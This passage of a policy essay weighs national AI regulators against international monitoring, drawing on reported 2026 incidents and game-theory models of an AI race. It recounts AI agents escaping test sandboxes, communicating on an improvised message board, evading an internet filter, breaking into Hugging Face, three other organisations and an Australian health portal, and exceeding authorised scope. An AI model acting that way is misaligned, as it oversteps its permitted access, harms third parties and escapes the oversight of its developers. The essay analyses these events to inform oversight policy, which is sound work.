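Huang thinks existing laws are enough until a gap clearly requires new ones. This is hard to combine with the too-fast argument. Waiting is sensible if the technology moves slowly enough for legislators to see a gap and fill it in time, but if it moves as fast as Downes and Thierer suppose, the new rules will come late. Someone also has to be watching the companies to see the gap at all.

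### Restraint without a rule

Huang's advice to a company that is unsure of a product is "don't release it". He says that if development seems to be getting out of control, the company should pause, fix the problem and carry on. He has even said that labs that cannot control their systems should shut down, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems* (2026). In each case, the company itself judges whether the condition is met.

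There is more evidence for this argument than one might expect, because companies really did hold back in 2026:

| Company | What it held back | Trigger | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Release of Muse, for several months | Its own work on safety and security | Yes |
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for its latest models, for two weeks (announced 18 August), and its largest planned run | The July attack on Hugging Face | Yes; the largest run resumed on 28 August |
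| Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests, for several weeks (announced 31 August) | Its models had breached three organisations during tests | Apparently |
| OpenAI | Work in which its most capable models use tools, including training (by 25 September) | An agent in training evaded an internet filter on 20 September | Not confirmed |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (reported 28 September) | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Not confirmed |

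The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Accounts differ on what prompted the September pause. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributes it to the bypass of the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

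OpenAI's shelved model is the best evidence for self-restraint. The company gave up a planned release because of its own tests, before the public had the model and without any law requiring it to. Meta's delay also came before any known harm from Muse. The other three pauses came after agents had escaped. Huang's advice would not have prevented those escapes, because they happened during training and testing, when there was no product to withhold. His proposal that lawmakers regulate AI products instead of AI itself, reported in *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026), has the same problem.

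Outsiders can confirm very little of this. They can see that a model isn't on sale, but a company might say it is being cautious when the model is late or too expensive to run. A pause in training is even harder to see, and the public knows about the 2026 pauses mainly because the companies announced them. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Zuckerberg has also committed Meta to using most of its computing power to serve people rather than for AI that improves itself. Only someone with access to Meta's internal records could tell whether it does. Zuckerberg wants more independent evaluators, but Xataka notes that he did not endorse the deeper access that Anthropic proposes.

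Restraint would also probably not last if a rival did not pause. Zuckerberg offers Muse as a counterexample: "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". But delaying one product for a few months is a much smaller sacrifice than halting frontier training, and a company can keep training its next model during the delay. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks. Nobody has yet seen a company stop for a year while a competitor caught up, and Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause even if others do not.

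Several leaders of these companies seem to share the doubt. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs set common limits on development based on how well researchers can understand and supervise their models (Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026)). Amodei wants governments to help because he thinks American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, prevents companies from coordinating on safety. Huang called an exemption from that law completely unnecessary, according to *Нам не нужны новые законы* (2026). If companies each set their own pace, as he thinks they should, every pause depends on whether the company that is falling behind is willing to wait.

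### National or international?

These arguments count against national regulators as well as international inspectors, and they are partly right. Liability can handle many moderate, traceable harms, fixed technical thresholds become outdated, and a company will sometimes stop before anyone is hurt. But someone outside the company still needs to check its sandboxes and confirm that any pause it announces is real.

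The supervisor could still be a national official. One government could require incident reports, make insurance compulsory and send inspectors into a test laboratory on its own territory without another state's permission. A competent domestic regulator could readily deal with the engineering faults LeCun describes.

Two of the gaps do cross borders. A national legislature, like Acme, has less reason to prevent damage that falls mostly on foreigners, and it cannot order a pause at a competitor in another country. Neither gap proves that an international inspectorate is necessary. Governments could agree to enforce each other's court judgments, for example, or two of them could agree to pause together. Someone who rejects self-regulation therefore still has to show that national regulators, acting alone or through such agreements, would not be enough.

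## Are national regulators enough?

The case for leaving supervision to national regulators is that frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China, whose governments can send inspectors to the developers' offices. The European Union hosts few developers, but they want to sell there and have to follow its rules to do so. If these three regulate well, people in Kenya or Chile benefit from the same tests without their governments signing an international agreement.

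Henna Virkkunen made the European version of this argument in Dublin on 14 October 2026, the day after the scientists called for an international body. According to ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026), she recalled the agents that had escaped over the summer and said that in the EU "we already have a legal framework to deal with this kind of challenge". She added that the framework covers every advanced model on the European market, whether the provider is based in Beijing, Shanghai or San Francisco.

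Virkkunen still wants international rules. In a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), she says that Brussels is pursuing them through the G7, the G20 and the UN, because incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders. Her comments therefore support the view that Europe has the laws it needs, but not that national laws are enough for the whole world.

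### What Brussels can demand

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Virkkunen says they must also have outside experts test the most capable ones. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains the powers, which escalate:

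- Under Article 91 the Office can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if they need it.
- Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
- Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

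These powers allow real verification. The Office can also interview staff, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Employees can use it without their company knowing, unlike those who approach Apollo's team at OpenAI.

So far the Office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission calls dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice". It has sent more than 30 formal requests for information, about 20 of them on copyright, according to TVN24. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing another outlet, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient. On 6 November the Office sent both companies a second set of questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which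 had affected Europe.

Explaining the second set, Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies do file incident reports, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has sometimes learned of incidents from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

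Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies, which it received on 24 November, and has imposed no penalty, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

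Four months is too short to call this a failure. Christoph points out that the Commission also issued no fines in the first year of enforcing its law on large online platforms. But its first fine under that law, against X in December 2025, came two years after it opened the case, and a frontier model may well be obsolete within two years. The AI Office is also small. It has about 125 staff for all its work, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, while a report that Christoph cites recommends at least 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Three European policy groups warned in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, for example about how much compute a company used.

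### American and Chinese rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, roughly two minutes of Meta's revenue, but the act provides for no routine check of whether developers follow their frameworks.

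New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a supervisory office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois goes further on verification and will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The White House accord calls for six companies to do this voluntarily, but it will then be a legal duty in at least one state.

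At the federal level, the process is voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models before and after release. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding. In October 2026, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Reuters reported this in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) and mentioned no penalty for failing to report an incident.

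China's Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion. Officials can also inspect the company and make it explain its training data. But much of the assessment concerns political content, so passing it is weak evidence that a model couldn't help someone attack a power station.

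| Law or process | Whom it covers | What it requires | Who verifies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; strictest duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | The AI Office, or experts it appoints | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher; loss of the market |
| California | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties only above $500m revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | No routine check; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1m per violation |
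| New York (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for repeat violations |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | Large frontier developers | Independent audit every year | An independent auditor | Civil penalties |
| US federal testing | Companies that agree | Early access to models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None |
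| China's 2023 measures | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration before launch | The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Warnings, suspension of the service |

### Models that never reach the market

A company may keep its most capable model in-house for months before selling it, and the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. If a company trains a model only to speed up its own research and sells nothing new, a regulator whose power comes from controlling a market may have no clear right to inspect the model.

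Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers this case. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, calls it "product legislation", focused on the moment a company puts something on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the act, say current rules do not apply to research, testing or development.

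The Commission's statements are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". But according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said it would not apply the rules during testing, and that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the Commission follows the official's version, Acme can be punished for a break-in, but the Commission has no clear power to inspect the sandbox beforehand. Ordering Acme to withdraw the model would also achieve nothing, since Acme never sold it.

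California's law does better here because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But Acme writes its own summaries. And as passed in 2025, the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Acme might therefore not have to report an agent that quietly broke into another company's servers.

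Better national laws could close most of this gap. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects foreign factories that make medicines for American patients and can block their products if they refuse. The EU could likewise require any company selling AI in Europe to open its internal testing to inspectors. This rule would not cover a developer that sells nothing in Europe, and inspections abroad would depend on the company's home government letting the inspectors in.

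### When the home government declines to regulate

Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. He has also resisted state regulation, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress could also override those laws. Without them, the United States, which has the most frontier developers, would rely mainly on voluntary testing.

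Europe's market power can make up for some of this. If keeping a separate European version of a model is expensive, a company may apply European safety rules everywhere, and Americans would benefit from a law their own government didn't want. But a company can also keep its product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because it considered the regulatory environment too unpredictable. It kept developing them elsewhere.

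The threat of exclusion is even weaker against open-weight models, because anyone can download and run them. The Commission could order DeepSeek to withdraw such a model from the European market, but thousands of people would already have copies.

Enforcement can also become a trade dispute. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for digital markets, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". A 3% fine on an American AI company could be ten times larger. European officials have to weigh the risk of a trade dispute before every serious case, however good their evidence is.

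The American position could change without a treaty. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A federal law with inspection powers and meaningful fines would do more to bring frontier developers under supervision than most international agreements could. But a later election could reverse the policy, and other countries would have no say in it.

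### Access that another government can cut off

Two episodes in 2026 showed how much other countries depend on Washington.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June as the public version of Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was available only to selected partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer worldwide rather than try to sort users by nationality.

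The Commerce Department issued the order as an export control directive. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model. The government was concerned that users could get around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for certain hacking-related tasks. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence, that the demonstration had revealed minor, already known flaws, and that the same standard could halt new releases across the industry. It called the order a misunderstanding (NDTV Profit, *Explained*, 2026) and disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026).

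The directive shows that a national government can stop a frontier model within hours, while in November the Commission was still exchanging letters about the summer's incidents. But the US government decided alone, on national security grounds, and foreign customers and regulators found out afterwards. It took the EU months to test Mythos after the American export control orders, The New Indian Express reports, and an EU official admitted anonymously that the problem could recur.

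Britain's AI Security Institute usually tests leading models before their release, but no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before it launched on 1 September. Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report covered in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". However, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless US authorities had cleared the model first.

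A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was at the UN that week arguing that the institute should play a leading role in AI safety. His government lobbied to have the request withdrawn, and on 12 October AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute would again be able to evaluate leading models before release. When Bloomberg asked how long this would last, Narayan said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when relying on someone else's technology, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

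The request came from a close ally and applied for about three weeks, but even in this limited dispute Britain could only lobby, despite having the best-funded testing institute of any government. A British law requiring early access would have helped against a reluctant company, but much less against the US government. In that case Anthropic would have faced opposite instructions from two governments, and its offices and most of its staff are in the United States.

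### What the institutes' network can do

The institutes already work together. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, and Christoph says it develops shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. Members have also run joint tests, including tests of the same model in several languages. Joint tests are useful because two institutes can get different results from the same model just by wording their questions differently.

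The network has no power to demand a model from a company, inspect a data centre or punish anyone. China was not a founding member. Membership doesn't guarantee access to models, since the United States and Britain both belonged when the US government asked companies to withhold models from the British institute. The network can help its members run better tests, but each member still has to get access on its own.

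### Recognising each other's checks

Defenders of national regulation can answer much of this by proposing mutual recognition, in which regulators agree to accept each other's findings without creating a new organisation. If an auditor in Illinois established that Acme had followed its safety framework, the AI Office could rely on the audit instead of sending its own experts. California could pass on what it learned about Acme's internal models, and Britain could share its jailbreak tests. Fewer outsiders would handle unreleased models, and Acme wouldn't have to repeat the same test for every government.

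Medicines regulation shows that large economies can rely on each other's national regulators. Under an agreement updated in 2017, the EU and the United States each rely largely on the other's inspections of its domestic drug factories. Each side assessed the other's inspectorates first, and the FDA finished assessing those of all the EU's member states in 2019. International audits of national aviation authorities rest on a similar idea, that regulators should themselves be checked.

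For AI, the first obstacle is finding inspections that other regulators could recognise. The FDA could rely on European inspectors because those inspectors had legal powers and worked to a common standard of good manufacturing practice. The EU's AI Office has legal powers, but the US federal government tests models only when companies agree, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. There is also no accepted standard for when a model is safe enough. Christoph suggests that other regulators could build on what the EU collects, but only if it is more than paperwork.

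A recognition agreement could also include a promise not to block a partner's access, which would have helped Britain in September. Such an agreement would do less for most other countries. Brazil or Nigeria could accept the results of American tests, but they have no frontier developers to test in exchange, so they would have little influence over what the tests covered or whether they saw the details.

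Governments find it hardest to accept each other's inspections where doing so matters most, between the United States and China, for example to confirm that both countries' companies have paused AI development. The European Union can accept the American government's word about a drug factory because that government gains little by lying. In an AI race, the American and Chinese governments could each gain a great deal by secretly letting their own companies continue, so neither would trust the other's certification.

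## What would international monitoring add?

American and Chinese regulators could together inspect almost every frontier developer. Supporters of international monitoring give four reasons why that would not be enough. AI can do damage in countries that have no power over its developer. A company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Governments have reasons to protect their own companies. And most countries share the risk but do not see the evidence about it.

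These arguments support different institutions. A duty to pass on information would largely address the first and last, while the other two may require inspectors and penalties.

### Damage abroad

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known incident of 2026. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gives the main dates:

- In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
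- On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident because agents had crashed an internal service. The leaders who handled it did not know about the message board. The company made repairs and resumed its tests.
- On 11 July, agents got into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its own systems. It made the connection to Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

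Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to a timeline by the blogger Philipp Dubach, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also told law enforcement, but could not say whose agents they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

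An international duty to report break-ins would not have helped before 20 July, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the break-in. A duty to report every escape from a test environment might have helped, because one was seen in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. But that news had not reached the right people inside OpenAI, so it might not have reached a regulator either.

After 16 July, a shared register of incidents could have saved a few days. An office that received Hugging Face's report could have asked the ten or so frontier developers whether they had been running such agents. OpenAI's agents were moving through the company's own networks until 19 July, so asking might have led OpenAI to stop them sooner. But OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so an office in Washington could have asked without foreign help.

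Australia's experience makes a better case for an international duty. In June an OpenAI agent accessed nonpublic files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI, an American company, knew of this in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, a delay of between ten days and almost six weeks. A government review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

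A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have cut at least a week from the delay if the report had gone to the affected country. Under California's law, reports go to the state's emergency office, so Australia would have to rely on that office to pass them on. No deadline would have helped between June and August, because OpenAI had not yet noticed.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Biometric Update attributes the breaches to a configuration error that gave the systems internet access. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the tests back to April, so the public may have learned of the earliest breach about three months after it happened. An international duty would have required Anthropic to tell the victims and their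 governments by a set date. It would have added to American law only if at least one of the three organisations was abroad.

At OpenAI, a good part of the delay came before the company understood what its own agents had done. A reporting duty can't shorten that part. Inspectors who read a test laboratory's logs might shorten it, but they could be American inspectors rather than international ones.

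One objection to the cross-border argument is that countries can warn each other without jointly monitoring anyone. They agreed to do so for nuclear accidents in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, in a convention that doesn't provide for inspections. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks countries should do whatever they can at the national level. But she counts detecting and sharing information about AI incidents among the tasks that cross borders (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*).

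Warnings would be much less useful if the damage became large and fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and the actual incidents did little economic harm. But if he is even roughly right, other countries will want someone to check the laboratory beforehand, and they will care a good deal about who does it.

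### Competitors who cannot slow down alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) and RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* both call AI development a prisoner's dilemma. A small example shows what this means and what monitoring could do about it.

Suppose Acme and one rival each decide whether to keep their safeguards or cut them to move faster. The numbers, which are only illustrative, show how good each outcome is for each company, with Acme's number first.

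| Game one | Rival keeps | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Acme keeps | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Acme cuts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival keeps its safeguards, Acme gets 4 by cutting its own and only 3 by keeping them. If the rival cuts, Acme gets 2 by cutting and 1 by keeping. Each company does better by cutting whatever the other does, so both cut and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both kept their safeguards. Promising each other to keep them doesn't help, because each company still gains by breaking the promise.

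Now add inspectors who catch a company that cuts its safeguards with probability *p*, and a penalty *F* for being caught. Cutting costs *pF* on average. Acme therefore compares 4 − *pF* with 3 if the rival keeps, and 2 − *pF* with 1 if the rival cuts. In both cases keeping becomes the better choice once

*pF* > 1

If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 10.

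Existing penalties may well be too small. If one point in the example is worth $1 billion, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would not deter Acme even if inspectors caught every violation. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, which is enough to deter it only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds.

In the same example, a government might hesitate to regulate alone. If Acme's government raises *pF* to 1.5 and the rival's government does nothing, the rival still cuts its safeguards. Acme now keeps its own, since 1 is better than 2 − 1.5, so Acme gets 1 and the rival gets 4. Acme would have been better off with no regulation. If both governments raise *pF* to 1.5, each company gets 3.

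*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this argument without the calculations. A state can sometimes use regulation to control a race to the bottom within its borders, but this is hard to do beyond them, and critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of falling behind.

But perhaps the payoffs are different. If losing control of AI would be a disaster for the winner too, Acme might prefer a safe draw to a dangerous victory:

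| Game two | Rival keeps | Rival cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Acme keeps | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Acme cuts | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here Acme does best by doing whatever the rival does. Let *q* be the probability, in Acme's view, that the rival keeps its safeguards. Then

- keeping is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 3*q*
- cutting is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*

Keeping safeguards is better once *q* is above one half. If each company thinks the other will probably keep its safeguards, both keep them, and neither has a reason to change course. If they distrust each other, both cut them. No penalty is necessary in this game. An inspectorate that published accurate reports could be enough, because Acme only needs to know what its rival is doing.

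The dispute over international monitoring is therefore partly about which game describes the real race. A monitoring body that cannot impose penalties would be close to useless in the first game, but it could solve the problem by itself in the second if both sides trusted its findings.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the situation resembles the second game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions that usually motivate a race, namely that superintelligent AI would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that racing would then raise the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, as well as undermining liberal democracy. They conclude that cooperation is in each side's interest.

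*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the question as open. Its model has four worlds, depending on how large a lead one side has and how it weighs a catastrophe against a rival's victory. The Preemption world resembles game one because racing is the only stable outcome, even if both states expect it to end badly. The Trust world resembles game two. In the Safe Harmony world, both sides pause, so monitoring adds little. In the last world, the leader would pause but the country behind would keep racing to catch up, so the leader would mostly learn from monitoring that it was pausing alone.

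American officials usually talk about AI as a race in which only winning matters. President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a New Indian Express column by the policy commentator Aditya Sinha, points out that such beliefs leave the least room for an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

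However, the numbers in these tables represent beliefs, which can change. A government that saw convincing evidence that its own AI was hard to control might move from the first game to the second. Sinha reports that in the four-world model, the country that is behind stops racing when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, rather than when its supply of chips falls. If that is right, incident data from American laboratories could do more than an export ban to slow Chinese developers, and data from Chinese laboratories could likewise slow American ones.

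The best reply to the race argument is that the closest competitors are in the same country. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the frontier. A single American regulator could inspect and fine both. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, goes further and says the two leaders can slow down without anyone's permission. The case for an international body therefore gets stronger as Chinese companies catch up. In 2026 it was weaker than much of the talk about a race with China suggests, but Axios notes that Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap.

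### What the companies ask for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for help in slowing the AI race, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warn that AI could develop "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. They say that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

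They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. They do not ask anyone to use the tools yet, though some headlines suggested a larger request. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a misaligned swarm might do. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time for safety research.

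Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sinha describes four increasingly ambitious versions of the last step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Amodei acknowledges that compliance will be hard to verify. He also wants tight controls on chip exports so that China doesn't overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

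These two aims are in tension. China has little reason to join a slowdown proposed by someone who also wants to preserve the American lead, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development. In November, Amodei turned mainly to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He lists five elements, including audits and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and still wants the United States to seek coordination with China. He now calls a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

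Critics argue that Anthropic is asking for rules that suit it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. Governments would require its rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Sinha cites the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works for their benefit. Requiring certificates for models with certain abilities would let the companies that already have them keep their market positions.

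This suspicion is reasonable, but it does not refute the race argument, because Anthropic could profit from a rule that everyone needs. A rule's details are a better guide to its merits than its sponsor's motives. A requirement for expensive paperwork would mostly burden companies that are behind, whereas a speed limit on AI that builds AI would bind the leaders first. Some incumbents also gain by blocking rules. Sinha reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) called the president in August and stopped a plan for an industry regulator, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories.

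Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will induce others to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top", but he admits that staying ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then pushing its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. In game one, Anthropic would be making it more attractive to cut safeguards while trying to persuade others to keep them.

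### Governments that shield their own companies

A government that can inspect its companies may prefer not to look too closely. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. A regulator who stopped a leading company from training its next model could hurt the savings of millions of voters.

An American official can also have a more principled reason to go easy on an American company, especially if a Chinese company is close behind. The official may agree with Anthropic that the country that builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use, and that this responsibility should rest with elected governments, not authoritarian ones.

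A government may also neglect harm because much of it falls in other countries. Suppose a safety rule costs American companies $10 billion and prevents $15 billion in expected damage, of which $6 billion would fall in the United States. The rule would leave the world as a whole $5 billion better off but the United States $4 billion worse off, so a government that counts only its own citizens' interests would reject it.

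Something similar happened with tax. In 2021 governments agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but Trump withdrew the United States when he returned to office. A former OECD chief of staff writes in IPS Journal that the withdrawal let technology giants grow richer and more powerful.

Foreign inspectors would not share a national regulator's reasons for ignoring a company's lapses. If they found that Acme had skipped a test and its national regulator had said nothing, the regulator would have to explain why. Even the prospect of that embarrassment might make the regulator more careful.

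But governments don't always shield their companies. The American order in June kept two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days, and Sinha notes that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March. The US government has been willing to hurt an American developer when it saw a threat to national security. It is less clear whether it would do so to protect people in other countries, such as Kenya or Chile.

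A more serious difficulty is that a government determined to protect its companies can refuse to admit inspectors, or leave the agreement later, as the United States did with the tax deal. Even with inspections, the United States in the example would still lose $4 billion, so other countries would have to offer something in return, such as equally strict rules for their own companies. International monitoring would therefore work best with a government that already wants to keep an agreement but is under pressure at home to make exceptions.

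### Countries that bear the risk without seeing the evidence

Stokel-Walker quotes the digital rights lawyer Nighat Dad, who says a few companies and their host governments control the brakes. She wants the UN to ensure that everyone else is not "simply the track that the AI race is run on".

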